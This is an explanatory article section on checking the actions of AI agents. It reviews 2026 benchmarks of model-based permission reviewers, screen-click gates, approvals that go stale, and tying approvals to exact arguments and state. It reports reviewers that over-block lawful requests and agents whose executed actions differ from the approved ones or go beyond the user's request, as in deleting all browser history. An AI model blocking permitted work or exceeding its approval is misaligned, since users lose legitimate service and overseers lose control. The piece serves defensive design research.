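The AuthorizationPairs benchmark in *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 such scenarios. Each has two lawful and two forbidden versions, which share the same action and differ only in the evidence of permission. Two of the eight model-based reviewers decided all 160 test cases correctly. Qwen3Guard allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions because a refund request contains no harmful content for it to detect.

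Counting only blocked actions can make a reviewer look better than it is. When one small model had to give a structured explanation, it blocked all 80 forbidden actions but let through only 10 of the 80 lawful ones. In 58 of the forbidden cases, the program blocked the action only because it couldn't read the model's output. With the output forced into a valid format, the model still blocked every forbidden action and let through 71 lawful ones.

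Adding a second model as a reviewer can also do more harm than good. On another 1,215 requests, the best single model wrongly approved one. Requiring a second model's approval prevented that error but blocked 171 lawful requests that the first had approved.

These 1,215 requests came with formal permission records, and the correct answers came from ordinary policy software that reads such records. A company that records each delegation and withdrawal in a database can therefore use code to check permission. It needs a model only to judge permission that people give or withdraw in conversation.

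### Clicks that don't declare their effects

A cancellation call specifies the booking it will change. An agent that controls a screen may send only "click" and a pair of coordinates, so a system that checks clicks against a rule would have to work out their effect from what is on the screen.

The benchmark *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests whether models can do this. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, but the browser's history also contains other sites. Deleting everything completes the request but also erases records the user didn't ask to delete. No written instruction forbids this, because the user didn't say to keep the other records.

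The best model correctly classified 79.9% of 324 proposed actions as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. It was only 50% accurate on the 58 actions from tasks with hidden risks like this one. Allowing every action would have scored 53%, because 31 of the 58 were harmless steps towards the goal.

Adding this model as a gate changed little in 45 complete tasks. Unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15, and safe completions stayed at 28. The gate turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it. The agent should use a tool call that names the records to delete, where the application offers one, instead of working through the screen, because a fixed rule can then check the names.

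### When the record changes after the check

A correct check can be out of date by the time the action runs. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an application approves changing the status of invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". Before the agent makes the change, the company puts the vendor on a blocklist. The agent then sends exactly the call the application approved, although the company no longer wants to pay.

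A cancellation check can also go out of date before the record is changed. A booking may be 23 hours and 58 minutes old when the gate checks it and more than 24 hours old when the customer confirms. In simulations of five self-adjusting systems, *Approved Too Late* (2026) found that between 5.3% and 48.4% of verdicts changed after eight further steps.

An approval should cover the exact arguments of an action. Otherwise, an agent could get approval to pay $50 to one company and then pay $500 to another. European payment rules already tie a customer's approval code to the amount and the payee, but agent software is often less strict. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) reports that the action that ran could differ from the one approved in four of the eight agent systems where this could be measured. *Agenra* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which each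 approval permits one exact call and can be used only once.

Tying the approval to the call's exact arguments would not have stopped the payment of invoice 4711, because the call never changed. The approval also has to become invalid when the facts behind it change. Checking a version number on the invoice would not be enough, because blocklisting the vendor changes the vendor's record but not the invoice. Zhang and colleagues' system, EffectMatch, ties each approval to the current state of the whole task and allows it to be used only once.

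The final check and the update also have to happen as one step, or the record could change between them. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes combining the two in a single tool. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, with this and two other measures, the share of runs with this kind of flaw fell from 12% to 8% on 66 tasks. The survey also notes that a web page can change after an agent plans a click but before it clicks.

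A database may also change more than the call requests. For example, marking the invoice as paid could trigger a database rule that adds a notification nobody approved. Where the database allows it, EffectMatch makes the change inside an open transaction, lists everything that changed, and saves the result only if it matches what was approved. In tests on 206 business tasks, it allowed every clean run and blocked every incorrect change tested.

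A payment through an outside bank has no open transaction to inspect. If the bank's reply gets lost, a retry could pay the vendor twice. EffectMatch marks the approval as used before sending the request, so the agent can't reuse the approval. EffectMatch also halts any work that depends on the payment while the outcome is unknown.
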